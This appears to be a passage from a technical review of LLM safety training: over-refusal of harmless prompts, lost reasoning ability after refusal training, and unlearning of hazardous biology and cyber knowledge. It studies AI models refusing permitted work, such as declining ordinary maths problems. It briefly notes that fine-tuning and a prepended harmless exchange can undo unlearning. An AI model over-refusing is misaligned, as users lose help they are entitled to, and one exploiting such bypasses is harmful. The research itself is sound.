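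Plain fine-tuning is therefore worth trying first, but it doesn't work reliably. It raised the share of XSTest prompts that Google's Gemma-7B answered from 70% to 81%, but lowered the share on OR-Bench-Hard from 62% to 58%. Lu and colleagues found that adding XSTest prompts to Llama-3-8B's refusal training didn't improve its OR-Bench-Hard result. Chen and colleagues had taken some of their training examples from OR-Bench-Hard and tested on other prompts from the same set. The two studies also used different models, but the contrast fits the finding that harmless examples help most when they resemble the requests the model wrongly refuses.

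### Harmfulness and refusal inside the model

A model may refuse a harmless request because it mistakes it for a harmful one, or it may recognize that the request is harmless and refuse anyway. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found evidence of the second case in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They compared a chat model's internal states at the end of the user's request and at the end of the fixed text that follows it, which marks the start of the model's turn. The states clustered by whether the request was harmful at the first point, and by whether the model refused at the second.

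They also extracted a direction from each point, a pattern of numbers that can be added to the model's internal states. Adding either direction can make the model refuse harmless requests. To tell the two directions apart, the researchers appended a question about whether the request could cause harm and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

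The first result is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects how the model classifies a request. The second is weaker evidence because refusals also often begin with "No", so the refusal direction might have produced that word regardless of whether the model judged the request harmful. In an online discussion of the paper, a reader questioned whether "No" should count as a refusal here, and the researchers accepted that the direction may just elicit refusal words.

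*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable while Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) studied the same two points with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect a property from a model's internal states. In the original aligned models, a probe at the end of the request flagged only 1% to 6% of OR-Bench-Hard prompts as harmful, while a probe just before the answer flagged 47% to 83%. The false alarm seems to arise between these two points.

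However, the first probe also missed many harmful requests from sources it hadn't trained on, flagging only 27% to 51% of them, compared with 97% to 99% for the second. Its false-alarm rate is therefore low partly because it flags fewer requests overall. Lu and colleagues also had difficulty separating harmful from harmless requests. When they sorted XSTest prompts into two groups by internal state, without using labels, the groups matched the true categories at most 76% of the time at any layer. This doesn't contradict the probe results, because a probe trained with labels can detect a difference that such sorting misses, but together the results suggest that the harmfulness signal is less clear for borderline requests than for obvious ones. Also, finding information with a probe doesn't show that the model uses it.

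In other areas too, models that recognise sensitive content can respond to it in different ways. *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) describes four models whose internal states all clearly marked politically sensitive questions, although one answered mostly with propaganda and another mostly with accurate information.

A developer correcting these refusals may therefore not need to teach the model what harm is. A few hundred well-chosen examples can be enough if they mainly change when the model refuses. But reducing refusal as a whole is a poor way to correct the problem. When Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, removed a single refusal direction from Llama-3.1-8B, refusals of harmful requests fell from 68% to 20%, while false refusals fell by less. False refusals also had different internal patterns depending on the task, such as translating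 a sentence or judging its tone, and edits tailored to each task worked better.

### The wording of refusals in the training data

The training replies matter as well as the harmful requests and their harmless neighbours. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) kept the requests the same and varied only how the replies declined them. A typical reply opens with a stock refusal ("I'm sorry, but I cannot help with that") and then gives reasons. Kim and Kim trained models on the full reply, the stock refusal alone, or the reasons alone, using 256 safety examples and 1,024 ordinary ones.

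The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B. OKTest is another set of harmless requests with risky-sounding words. The last two columns cover harmful requests.

| Training reply | XSTest answered | OKTest answered | AdvBench answered | MaliciousInstruct answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then reasons | 39% | 41% | 2% | 2% |
| Stock refusal only | 48% | 44% | 3% | 2% |
| Reasons only | 71% | 60% | 2% | 6% |
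| Reasons that name the requested act | 80% | 72% | 4% | 5% |

Leaving out the stock refusal almost doubled the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the model answered. When the refusal was moved to the end of the reply, the model answered 60% of them, so putting it first causes much of the damage. Reasons that named the act ("counterfeiting money is illegal") worked better than reasons that referred only to "this kind of behavior".

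Further tests suggest that repeating the same opening contributes more to over-refusal than the refusal wording does. When every reasons-only reply began with "Thank you for asking!", the answer rate on XSTest fell from 71% to 44%, although the phrase is not a refusal. With fifteen differently worded refusals, the rate was 55%, higher than with one fixed refusal. A fixed opening gives all the harmful examples the same first words, and the model can learn to produce those words in response to any risky-looking term.

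Kim and Kim tested this by adding the stock refusal only to replies to requests that contained a chosen keyword, about 51 of the 256. When the keyword was "shoot", the share of harmless questions containing it that were answered, such as how to shoot a good photo, fell from 88% to 72%. The rates for questions containing three of the other four keywords hardly changed. For questions containing "money", the rate fell from 60% to 36% when "money" was the keyword, but it also fell to 42% when any of the other words was, so most of that drop had another cause.

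The loss of safety appears small. On MaliciousInstruct, the share of harmful requests answered rose from 2% to 6%, or from 0% to 2% with GPT-5.1 as the judge. On four tests that include disguised harmful requests, the reasons-only model answered 20% on average and the model with full replies 21%. The advantage on harmless requests held for models from 2 to 72 billion weights and for up to 2,048 safety examples. All were base models with no earlier chat or safety training, so the effect on a finished commercial model could be smaller.

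### An order of work

A developer who suspects that refusals have spread should first switch off any classifier and confirm that the refusals come from the model itself. Correcting them then takes four steps.

1. **Extract the triggers.** Have a language model strip the harmful intent from each harmful training request and keep the rest. A person should check a sample, because automatic extraction can miss subtle harm. Set some triggers aside for testing, or the later results will show only that the model memorised its training examples. A developer who doesn't have the original harmful examples can start from harmless prompts that the model refuses, much as Chen and colleagues did.

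2. **Test paraphrases.** Send the triggers and progressively looser versions to the model as it was before refusal training and as it is now. If refusals fade quickly as the wording changes, a small set of matched examples may be enough. If even the loosest versions fail, the refusal has spread widely, and the developer should also check α and the wording of the training refusals.

3. **Add matched harmless examples.** Pair the remaining triggers with full, helpful answers and train again with the harmful examples still in the mix. Rewriting the stock refusals as specific reasons is worth trying too, but in a separate run, so that the effect of each change is visible.

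4. **Retest harmful requests.** Harmless training data can weaken refusals by itself. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned seven chat models on 1,600 Alpaca examples each, three times per model, and all 21 runs answered more harmful requests than before, by a median of 22 percentage points. Their training contained no refusals, so a mix that keeps the harmful examples should be safer, but only a test can confirm it.

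The retest needs a judge that reads whole replies, because a model trained to decline by giving reasons may never write "I can't". It also needs enough prompts, since a model that answers none of 100 harmful requests could still have a true failure rate of about 3%. Finally, it needs to cover more than one training run. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, runs that differed only in their random starting point varied by up to 26 percentage points in the share of harmful requests the model answered.

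## Checking for lost reasoning ability after safety training

A model that has stopped refusing harmless questions may still answer them worse than it did before safety training. Reasoning models can lose the most ability because they write out many steps before answering. In the best-known experiment, safety training halved one such model's average score on hard maths and science questions. Later studies used different training data and methods and reduced the loss to a few points or less, so most of it seems to depend on how the safety training is done.

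### From alignment tax to safety tax

Askell and colleagues ran the first tests of the alignment tax using only a prompt, and any harm from a prompt can be undone by deleting it, which isn't possible with training. Wang and colleagues credit Lin and colleagues with the first comprehensive study of the tax. Lin and colleagues found that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chat models on people's preferences, made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and general questions. Merging models reduced the loss more than the other remedies tested, but a slight loss remained.

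The problem is more pressing for reasoning models because reasoning can weaken safeguards, so developers often add safety training afterwards. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested Alibaba's Qwen3 models with thinking mode on and off, a switch that leaves the weights unchanged. Turning thinking on raised the share of unsafe final answers by 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points across all four model sizes.

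### The Safety Tax experiment

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, started from s1.1-32B, a reasoning model that other researchers built from Alibaba's Qwen-32B. They fine-tuned all its weights on 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals, in five passes (epochs). One version of the training set used direct refusals, in which the reasoning is always the sentence "I should not answer this question!" The other used reasoned refusals from SafeChain, a public set of safety examples. These discuss the request at length before declining it.

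The table shows correct answers on AIME24 (a maths competition), GPQA (multiple-choice science questions at PhD level) and MATH500 (advanced maths problems). The harmful score is the share of 1,000 harmful prompts that received a harmful answer.

| Model | AIME24, of 30 | GPQA, of 198 | MATH500, of 500 | Average accuracy | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B, before reasoning training | 5 | 80 | 326 | 40.76% | 16.70% |
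| s1.1-32B | 12 | 116 | 458 | 63.40% | 60.40% |
| With direct refusals | 4 | 70 | 244 | 32.49% | 0.80% |
| With reasoned refusals | 9 | 102 | 437 | 56.31% | 30.80% |

After training on direct refusals, the model lost 268 of its 586 correct answers and scored below the Qwen model it came from. After training on reasoned refusals, it lost only 38, but it still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the harmful prompts.

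The average weights the three tests equally, so one AIME problem counts as much as about 17 MATH500 problems. With reasoned refusals, three AIME problems account for 3.3 of the 7.1 points lost. This fall from 12 correct answers to 9 is weak evidence of lost reasoning ability, because a model that solves 40% of such problems on average will often get three more or three fewer right in a set of 30 by chance. The fall from 12 to 4 (40.00% to 13.33%) is harder to attribute to chance, and chance can't explain the fall from 458 to 244 on MATH500.

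Huang and colleagues report accuracy but not how many of the wrong answers were refusals. Xue and colleagues found that refusal training can make a model decline almost every school maths problem. A later study trained a smaller s1.1 model on the same direct refusals and found that the model kept repeating phrases such as "I should not answer this question". Some of the wrong maths answers may therefore be refusals of problems the model could still solve.

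### The loss varies between models

Huang and colleagues concluded that there "seems to be an unavoidable trade-off" between safety and reasoning. They also tested two other reasoning models built on the same Qwen model, and in those results the amount of reasoning ability lost for a given gain in safety doesn't seem to be fixed. The table shows how reasoned refusals affected each model.

| Model | GPQA before | GPQA after | Harmful score before | Harmful score after |
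|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 58.59% | 51.52% | 60.40% | 30.80% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 55.56% | 54.55% | 50.70% | 42.10% |
| LIMO-32B | 49.49% | 41.41% | 29.50% | 30.50% |

The DeepSeek model lost about one point, or two correct answers, but it also gained much less safety than s1.1-32B. Those two results are consistent with a trade-off between safety and reasoning, but LIMO-32B's result is not, because it lost 16 correct answers and became no safer. Training on direct refusals made all three models much safer and lowered each one's GPQA score by 15 to 23 points.

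The strength of the training matters too, but not equally for every model. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, trained an extra layer on general preference data, which favours helpful, honest and harmless answers. They left the original model intact, so they could mix the two when choosing each next word:

mixed scores = λ × scores with the extra layer + (1 − λ) × scores without it

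At λ = 0 the training has no effect, at λ = 1 it has its full effect, and higher values exaggerate it. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, the school maths test.

| λ | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.22% | 57.01% |
| 0.5 | 77.75% | 60.05% |
| 1 | 72.71% | 60.65% |
| 1.5 | 68.99% | 57.92% |
| 2 | 65.50% | 54.74% |

At full strength, Qwen lost 9.5 points and Llama gained 3.6. Both models improved by a similar amount on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, so the training did affect Llama. This was not refusal training, so the results don't show how much reasoning ability safety training removes. But the same data at the same strength helped one model and hurt the other, which suggests that alignment doesn't reduce reasoning ability by a fixed amount.

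### Explanation 1: short reasoning in the training data

Training on direct refusals teaches the model to stop thinking after one sentence. If the habit spreads to maths, accuracy should fall. In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues trained an extra layer for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on short maths solutions, with no safety examples. At full strength, the layer reduced the average length of an AIME24 answer from 10,576 tokens (pieces of words) to 619, and accuracy from 51.67% to 11.25%. Shorter reasoning alone can therefore cause a loss as large as the one in the Safety Tax experiment.

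Cutting the reasoning short can also make a model safer. *SafeChain* (2025), the paper that introduced the dataset, reports that forcing the same DeepSeek model to skip its reasoning, without any training, raised the share of safe answers to a set of harmful requests from 36.4% to 99.7%. Direct refusals may work partly in this way, which would explain why they bring the largest gain in safety and the largest loss in maths. If so, the trade-off would be avoidable, since a model could learn to stop early only on harmful requests.

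Short reasoning can't be the whole explanation, though. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained s1.1-7B on three safety datasets. One of them, R1-ACT, has the model work out what the request means, assess whether it is harmful, and then decide how to answer. Training on R1-ACT still reduced average reasoning accuracy from 57.8% to 21.1%, almost as low as with direct refusals (18.5%).

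### Explanation 2: a mismatch with the model's own style

Xie and colleagues attribute the loss of reasoning ability to training on examples written by people or other models, which differ from what the model itself would write. To reduce this difference, they have the model rewrite each example's reasoning and answer in its own words. If a rewrite is too long or comments on the task itself, they use the original text instead. They then train on the resulting examples as usual.

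| Training of s1.1-7B | Reasoning accuracy | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 38.3% |
| Direct refusals | 18.5% | 99.5% |
| Direct refusals, rewritten | 48.7% | 96.3% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 98.4% |
| R1-ACT, rewritten | 42.3% | 98.4% |
| STAR-1 (reasoning about written safety policies) | 40.7% | 98.4% |
| STAR-1, rewritten | 44.1% | 98.1% |

With direct refusals, rewriting the examples recovered about three quarters of the lost accuracy. For the larger s1.1-32B, accuracy fell from 68.4% to 47.0% after ordinary training, but only to 60.1% with rewritten examples. But protection also weakened, as the 32B model's rate of safe responses to WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests, fell from 91.6% to 82.0%.

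These results show that the choice of examples matters a great deal, but they don't prove that style is the reason, because rewriting a fixed sentence a thousand times also makes the reasoning longer and more varied. A better test would compare the model's own rewrites with equally long and varied rewrites by a different model.

Small differences in these results also deserve little weight. Two of the study's tests include the same condition, 600 unrewritten direct refusals, but accuracy was 16.4% in one and 29.0% in the other. That 12.6-point gap is much larger than the 3.4-point gain with STAR-1. The researchers also capped answers at 5,000 tokens, which penalises long reasoning. Before safety training, s1.1-7B scored 28.7% on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, while an ordinary Qwen model of the same size scored 57.4%.

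In one variant, Xie and colleagues trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Training on the rewritten refusals raised safe responses to 98.7% and reasoning accuracy to 59.2%. But training on the unrewritten refusals left safe responses at exactly 38.3%, as if no training had happened. The result is promising, but this comparison can't show that rewriting protected the reasoning.

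*ThinkSafe* (2026) describes a related method in which the model generates its own safety examples from the start. It also reports a good balance between safety and reasoning.

### Explanation 3: updates that conflict

A change to the weights that makes a model safer can also harm its reasoning. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, estimate the harm with the same kind of dot product that Chen and colleagues used for refusals. Adding the safety update to a training step costs reasoning approximately

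−η × (g_safety · g_reasoning)

Here η is again the step size. The safety update helps reasoning when the two gradients align and harms it when they conflict.

Their method starts with brief fine-tuning on 100 safety examples, then uses reinforcement learning. A language model scores each reply to a harmful request on whether its reasoning assesses the danger, whether it contains anything harmful, whether its reasoning and answer agree, and whether it offers something useful. The same training includes maths and coding tasks with checkable answers, and gradient projection removes the part of each safety update that conflicts with training on these tasks.

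Average scores on five tests of maths, coding and knowledge hardly changed. They went from 45.94% to 47.39% for a model with 1.5 billion weights, from 65.50% to 64.82% for one with 7 billion, and from 73.35% to 73.84% for one with 14 billion. The 7-billion-weight model's average safety score rose from 44% to 93%.

Some losses don't show in the averages. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the 7B model fell from 39.76% to 33.73%, and the 14B model lost three points on a knowledge exam. The models also had extra practice in maths and coding, which could mask losses caused by the safety training. Isolating those losses would require a comparison with a model that had the same practice but no safety training, but the main results compare each model only with its original version.

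Conflict between updates seems to explain only a small part of the lost reasoning ability. Without gradient projection, the 7B model lost another 1.2 points on LiveCodeBench and about 2.5 on MATH-500. Leaving out the maths and coding tasks lowered the same scores by 3.6 and 2.5 points. These losses are much smaller than the 39 points that s1.1-7B lost with direct refusals. Even reinforcement learning with a single reward for safe replies lowered the three models' averages by only 0.9 to 3.8 points.

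A model that keeps its reasoning ability can still refuse too many harmless requests. In a separate test of harmless requests that look risky, false refusals rose from about 5% before the safety training to 22% after it, even when the training data included harmless examples. Without those examples, false refusals reached 48%.

### Can safety training improve reasoning?

*SafeChain* reports that training on its 40,000 reasoned examples preserved maths and coding skills and may even have improved them. Huang and colleagues say their results contradict this.

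The detailed scores are mixed. A 7B DeepSeek model rose from 83.4% to 83.6% on MATH-500 but fell from 12 to 10 correct answers on AIME. An 8B model rose from 5 to 13 correct answers on AIME but got 17 fewer right on MATH-500. If its reasoning had improved that much, its score on MATH-500, which is easier and much larger, should have risen too.

The largest apparent gain may come from the test settings. The 7B model's score on HumanEval, a programming test, rose from 39.0% to 63.4% after safety training. But Sun and colleagues measured 89.63% for the same model without safety training, so the 39.0% probably reflects how the test was run. *SafeChain* mentions a problem with repetitive output on coding tests, and the training may have reduced the repetition without improving the model's programming.

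Apart from these gains, the two studies mostly agree. *SafeChain* took its examples from one DeepSeek model and tested them on others. Huang and colleagues also found almost no loss when they used such examples on a DeepSeek model, and suggested that the matching style explained this. Safety gains were modest in both studies. In *SafeChain*, the 7B model's safe responses rose from 36.4% to 53.4% on one test and from 49.6% to 61.2% on another.

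The same paper also shows how much damage the wrong training examples can do. When GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, wrote the answers to the same 40,000 requests, the 7B model's share of safe responses rose above 95%, but its LiveCodeBench score fell from 39.3% to 14.5%.

### Is the tax inherent?

The large losses come from how the safety training is done. Changing only the kind of refusal cut the loss from 31 points to 7 on the same model with the same number of examples. Rewriting the examples recovered most of a similar loss with little harm to safety, and reinforcement learning that included reasoning tasks kept the average score almost level. LIMO-32B lost accuracy without becoming safer, so a gain in safety can't explain its loss.

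A small loss of reasoning ability may be unavoidable. Rewriting still left gaps of 8 to 15 points, and the 7B model still lost six points on one programming test with Sun and colleagues' method. Nobody has shown that a model can become much safer with no loss on any test and no rise in false refusals. But the studies don't show that the remaining losses are unavoidable, since each new recipe has tended to shrink them.

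Less training may also help. Xie and colleagues raised s1.1-7B's safe responses from 38.3% to between 88% and 98% with only 10 examples, depending on the set. The model then answered only 30% to 52% of the harmless XSTest prompts, down from 100%, so training on few examples doesn't prevent over-refusal. Latif and colleagues used 30 prompts, rewarded helpful answers to harmless requests, and pulled the model back towards its original weights. They report that a 3B reasoning model became safer and largely kept its maths accuracy, but this is a single case study.

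Evidence from very large models is more limited. Sun and colleagues applied their method to DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights, and its score on MMLU, the broad knowledge exam, fell from 86.63% to 85.29%. The small drop is reassuring, but MMLU depends less on long reasoning than AIME does, and R1, released in January 2025, is far behind today's best models. DeepSeek's report says a later training stage was meant to make R1 more helpful and harmless while "simultaneously refining its reasoning capabilities", but this describes the stage's aim rather than a measured result.

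Outsiders seldom have a version of a commercial frontier model from before safety training to compare with the released one. Comparing Fable 5.1 with Mythos 5.1 doesn't help, because the two have the same weights. Some open projects release earlier versions. For example, Latif and colleagues could compare twelve versions of OLMo 3 from different stages of training.

### How to run the check

A developer should test the model from just before safety training and the finished model with identical settings and a generous length limit, and list each test's result separately. Scores from other studies are a poor substitute because they vary too much. Published AIME24 scores for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B without safety training include 40.0%, 51.67% and 56.67%, a wider spread than many of the losses the developer is trying to measure. If the safety training also includes maths or coding practice,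 the developer should also test a third model that gets only that practice.

Evaluators need to count answers cut off by the length limit separately from refusals and wrong answers, and it helps to record the average length of the reasoning. If that length falls sharply along with accuracy, the model may have stopped reasoning without losing the ability to do it. Evaluators can test this by making the model reason at length on the problems it now fails. If it then answers correctly, the training examples are the first thing to change.

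## Removing hazardous knowledge without damaging nearby knowledge

Unlearning deliberately removes knowledge from a model, unlike safety training, which can remove abilities by accident. The hard part is removing hazardous knowledge without damaging related knowledge. For example, a model that no longer knows how to make a virus spread more easily should still be able to explain how a vaccine works. Current methods don't achieve this reliably. Those that remove a lot of hazardous knowledge also tend to damage knowledge of related subjects or general knowledge, while a recent method that mostly avoids this damage usually leaves the hazardous facts in place.

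### Three ways to make a model forget

Suppose a developer wants a model to forget how to enhance pathogens. The forget set might contain research papers on the subject, and the retain set might contain other biology or general text. Many methods then fine-tune the model to lower a combined loss:

L = L_forget + α × L_retain

A larger α gives more weight to preserving behaviour on the retain set. The methods differ mainly in the forget term.

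Gradient ascent is the simplest. Ordinary training makes the words of a text more probable, and gradient ascent does the reverse on the forget set:

L_forget = average of log P(y | x)

Here y is the text to forget and x is the prompt before it. The logarithm has no lower limit, so an example keeps changing the weights even after the model has forgotten it. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) tried to make a small Llama 2 model forget part of TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. With gradient ascent alone, these updates soon reduced the model's general performance to zero and turned its answers into gibberish.

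Their alternative, negative preference optimisation (NPO), multiplies each example's gradient by a weight:

w = 2P^β / (P^β + P₀^β)

P is the current probability of the text, P₀ is its probability in the original model, and β controls how sharply the weight falls. At the start P equals P₀, so w is 1. With β = 1, w is only 0.18 when P has fallen to a tenth of P₀, so examples affect training less as the model forgets them. When the task was to forget 10% of the authors, NPO with a retain term was the only method tested that kept most of the model's general performance and also produced a model that a statistical test could not clearly distinguish from one that had never seen those authors.

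Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the model's internal states instead of its output probabilities. It comes from *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), which also introduced WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. RMU has two loss terms:

L_forget = average of ‖h_new(x) − c·u‖² over the forget set

L_retain = average of ‖h_new(x) − h_old(x)‖² over the retain set

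h_old and h_new are the internal states at one chosen layer before and after the change, u is a random direction, and c sets how far to push. The first term drives the states for hazardous text towards a meaningless target, which leaves the later layers with little to work on. The second holds the states for other text where they were.

### The 2024 results

The first version of the WMDP paper used CUT, a forerunner of RMU. CUT took its direction from the difference between the model's states when a prompt described it as a novice and when a prompt described it as an expert, whereas RMU uses a random direction. The table shows accuracy before and after unlearning. Every question has four options, so guessing gives 25%.

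| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 65.5% → 29.3% | 42.9% → 24.9% | 58.5% → 57.0% |
| Yi-34B | 76.3% → 30.9% | 45.8% → 29.2% | 72.9% → 69.0% |

RMU showed the same pattern. It sharply reduced hazardous knowledge and largely preserved the MMLU average, as well as scores in college biology and college computer science. But accuracy dropped greatly in virology and computer security, the MMLU subjects closest to the forget sets.

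The choice of retain set helps explain this. Li and colleagues collected biology and cybersecurity texts to retain, but CUT worked better with general Wikipedia text, because texts similar to the forget set retaught the model what it was supposed to forget. A distant retain set avoids this problem but provides no information about which parts of virology to keep. Li and colleagues didn't try to unlearn chemistry, because they were less sure that the benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability.

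It is also doubtful how much knowledge RMU removed. Probes trained on the model's internal states did little better than chance, but the WMDP paper concedes that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". Brief fine-tuning has defeated leading unlearning methods, which supports that reading, so a low WMDP score is weak evidence of safety if attackers can fine-tune the model.

Newer methods are designed to be more selective. For instance, *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises RMU and similar methods for disturbing internal features indiscriminately, even where hazardous and harmless knowledge overlap.

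### Why neighbours suffer

A model doesn't store each subject in separate weights, so unlearning one subject can also affect similar texts, just as refusal training does. If the model represents a passage on enhancing a virus and a passage on designing a vaccine with many of the same features, an update that makes the first improbable also disrupts the model's predictions on the second.

Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, gives three reasons why harmless and hazardous knowledge overlap so much in dual-use subjects. Harmless and hazardous texts share technical vocabulary. The early layers of a model mostly process vocabulary and grammar, so they treat both kinds of text alike. And a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so a single neuron helps represent several features. Finding the weights that matter for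 the forget set is therefore not enough. Citalamangalam Kumaran, Parakkal Unni and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning*, score each weight by its importance to the forget set minus its importance to the retain set, and change only the highest-scoring weights. They developed this method for image classifiers, where the same overlap occurs.

An average can hide the resulting damage almost completely. In another image study, *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) deleted half of the couch pictures from a training set with 100 classes. They compared several unlearning methods with retraining from scratch on the remaining pictures. One method, influence unlearning, scored 99.6% on all retained pictures, against 99.9% for the retrained model. On the retained couch pictures, it scored only 74.6%, against 99.7% for the retrained model. Couch pictures made up only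 about 0.5% of the retained pictures, so a 25-point loss on them lowered the overall average by about 0.13 points.

### How far the damage spreads

Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PREUNLEARN*, measured damage to language models at three distances from the forget set: on the set itself, on other passages about the same subject, and on passages about other subjects. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten subjects and built 100 forget sets of 50 passages each, with ten sets per subject. They unlearned each set separately in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using gradient ascent, NPO and UNDIAL, which trains a model on an adjusted version of its own predictions.

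The main measure was perplexity, which rises as a text becomes less predictable to the model. A ratio of 2 means perplexity doubled after unlearning. For Llama with gradient ascent, the average ratio was 5.20 on the forget set, 3.80 on the same subject and 2.42 on other subjects. The order was the same for both models and all three methods, but the ratios varied greatly. With NPO and UNDIAL, even the forget set's ratio was only 1.05 to 1.65.

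Su and colleagues also gave the Llama models multiple-choice questions about the passages, because perplexity can rise without the model losing facts.

| Passages | Perplexity ratio | Correct before | Correct after gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 4.97 | 61.4% | 52.1% |
| Same subject | 3.49 | 57.9% | 54.3% |
| Other subjects | 2.31 | 59.0% | 56.2% |

The model still answered more than half of the questions about the material it was supposed to forget. It also lost about one point of accuracy on unrelated subjects for every three points of intended loss, which is a poor trade-off. Damage depended less on closeness to the removed material when measured by accuracy than by perplexity, with accuracy falling only 0.7 points more on the same subject than on others. This check covered only one model and one method.

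Su and colleagues then tried to predict the damage before any unlearning. Their target was

ρ = log(perplexity ratio on the test passages) / log(perplexity ratio on the forget set)

A ρ of 0 means the unlearning did not affect the test passages, and a ρ of 1 means it affected them as much as the forget set. For Llama with gradient ascent, ρ calculated from the averages is about 0.81 for passages on the same subject as the forget set and 0.54 for passages on other subjects. The predictors used 80 features of the two sets, such as their length, variety and similarity. The most informative feature was the distance between the centres of the two sets in a numerical map of meaning. The closer the sets were, the greater the damage.

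When the researchers left out one subject at a time and predicted its results from the rest, the best predictors explained 82% to 87% of the variation in ρ for gradient ascent and UNDIAL. For NPO, they explained 82% in Llama but only 53% in Qwen. It is less clear how well they rank the risks, because the paper's text reports rank correlations of up to 0.93 for gradient ascent and 0.86 to 0.90 for UNDIAL, while a table for Llama under the same procedure gives 0.54 and 0.59. Even if the lower figures are correct, a developer could use the predictors to decide which neighbouring subjects to test first, but not which tests to skip.

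The predictor must be trained on completed unlearning runs, so it saves work only for a developer who plans many more of them. It also hasn't been tried on RMU. A developer with a single forget set would do better to run the three-distance test directly, with questions on the hazardous topic, the most closely related harmless topics and unrelated subjects.

### Protecting the harmless side of a dual-use subject

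Ronchetti's method, orthogonal boundary unlearning, tries to prevent damage to neighbours by restricting which changes the training can make. It runs harmless questions from the dual-use field through the model and records the internal states entering certain layers. It then finds a small set of directions, V, that accounts for 95% of the strength of those states. The output of a layer with weights W and input h becomes

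W h + ΔW (I − V Vᵀ) h

ΔW is the change that unlearning makes. The factor (I − V Vᵀ) removes the part of h that lies along the protected directions, so ΔW acts only on the rest. If h lies entirely along those directions, the output stays the same. In the last quarter of the layers, the protected directions took up only 8% of the available dimensions on average, which left most dimensions free for unlearning.

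The training used gradient ascent on hazardous cybersecurity texts. The test used 519 pairs of questions, each with one hazardous and one harmless question from the same field. The table shows the results before and after training.

| Model | Hazardous questions answered | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22.5% → 3.9% | 49.3% → 48.0% | 73.9% → 72.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 30.6% → 23.3% | 41.1% → 40.6% | 57.1% → 56.3% |
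| SmolLM3-3B | 98.8% → 99.6% | 42.7% → 42.1% | 58.0% → 58.2% |
| Granite-4.2-3B | 78.0% → 66.9% | 38.4% → 28.1% | 52.4% → 32.3% |

The first two columns show that Qwen stopped answering most hazardous questions, but its knowledge, as measured by multiple-choice questions, barely changed. Ronchetti concludes that the method mainly steers the model towards refusing. That also explains why it had no effect on SmolLM3, which almost never refused before the method was applied. Only Granite lost much hazardous knowledge, and its general knowledge score also fell by 20 points.

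After the training, the models still answered 99.8% to 100% of the harmless questions, but the score counts wrong answers too, so it is weak evidence that harmless expertise survived. Ronchetti also tried an ordinary version of the training on Qwen, without the protected directions, and found no loss on this measure, so the measure can't show that the protection worked. A convincing test would grade the answers for correctness.

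Resistance to attack was mixed. In a separate test on Qwen, the unlearned model answered 1.5% of hazardous questions, but 15.8% when the prompt began with one harmless question and its answer. In another test, 100 steps of further training on hazardous texts did not restore the lost WMDP accuracy, while the unprotected version regained half of its loss within 30 steps. But the protected model had little to regain, because it had lost only 1.2 points, or about 24 of 1,987 questions.

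### Which losses are errors?

So far, any loss outside the forget set has counted as damage. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that some of these losses are exactly what unlearning should produce. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Unlearning means removing the influence of a precisely specified forget set from a trained model.
2. It succeeds if the result is practically indistinguishable from a model trained from scratch without that set.
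3. Training on the forget set can help to produce abilities that go well beyond the examples in it.
4. A model trained without the set may lack such an ability.
5. In that case, a successfully unlearned model must lack it too.

The paper's example is a company that trains a model on another company's mathematical reasoning without permission and later has to remove it. If the model can no longer reproduce that reasoning but is still better at mathematics because of it, the influence remains. Conversely, if permitted documents contain the same facts as the forget set, a model trained without the forget set would still know them, so the unlearned model should too.

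The argument is valid, so the dispute is over its second premise. Retraining a large model just for the comparison is rarely affordable. Yoon and colleagues reply that the cost doesn't change what the word means, and that researchers can use a smaller retrained model or an earlier checkpoint as a stated substitute. The more serious objection for a safety team is that equivalence to retraining is the wrong goal. Someone who wants to prevent a biological attack doesn't care which document taught the model a dangerous procedure. Yoon and colleagues accept this aim as legitimate but want another name for it, and they classify WMDP as a test of capability suppression.

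Whether a loss is an error therefore depends on which of the two goals the developer has.

| What the model loses | Goal: delete particular data | Goal: suppress a hazardous ability |
|---|---|---|
| A dangerous procedure that permitted documents also describe | Error | Intended |
| A harmless skill that only the deleted data taught | Follows from the goal | Error |
| Introductory virology learned from other sources | Error | Error, unless the policy deliberately covers it |

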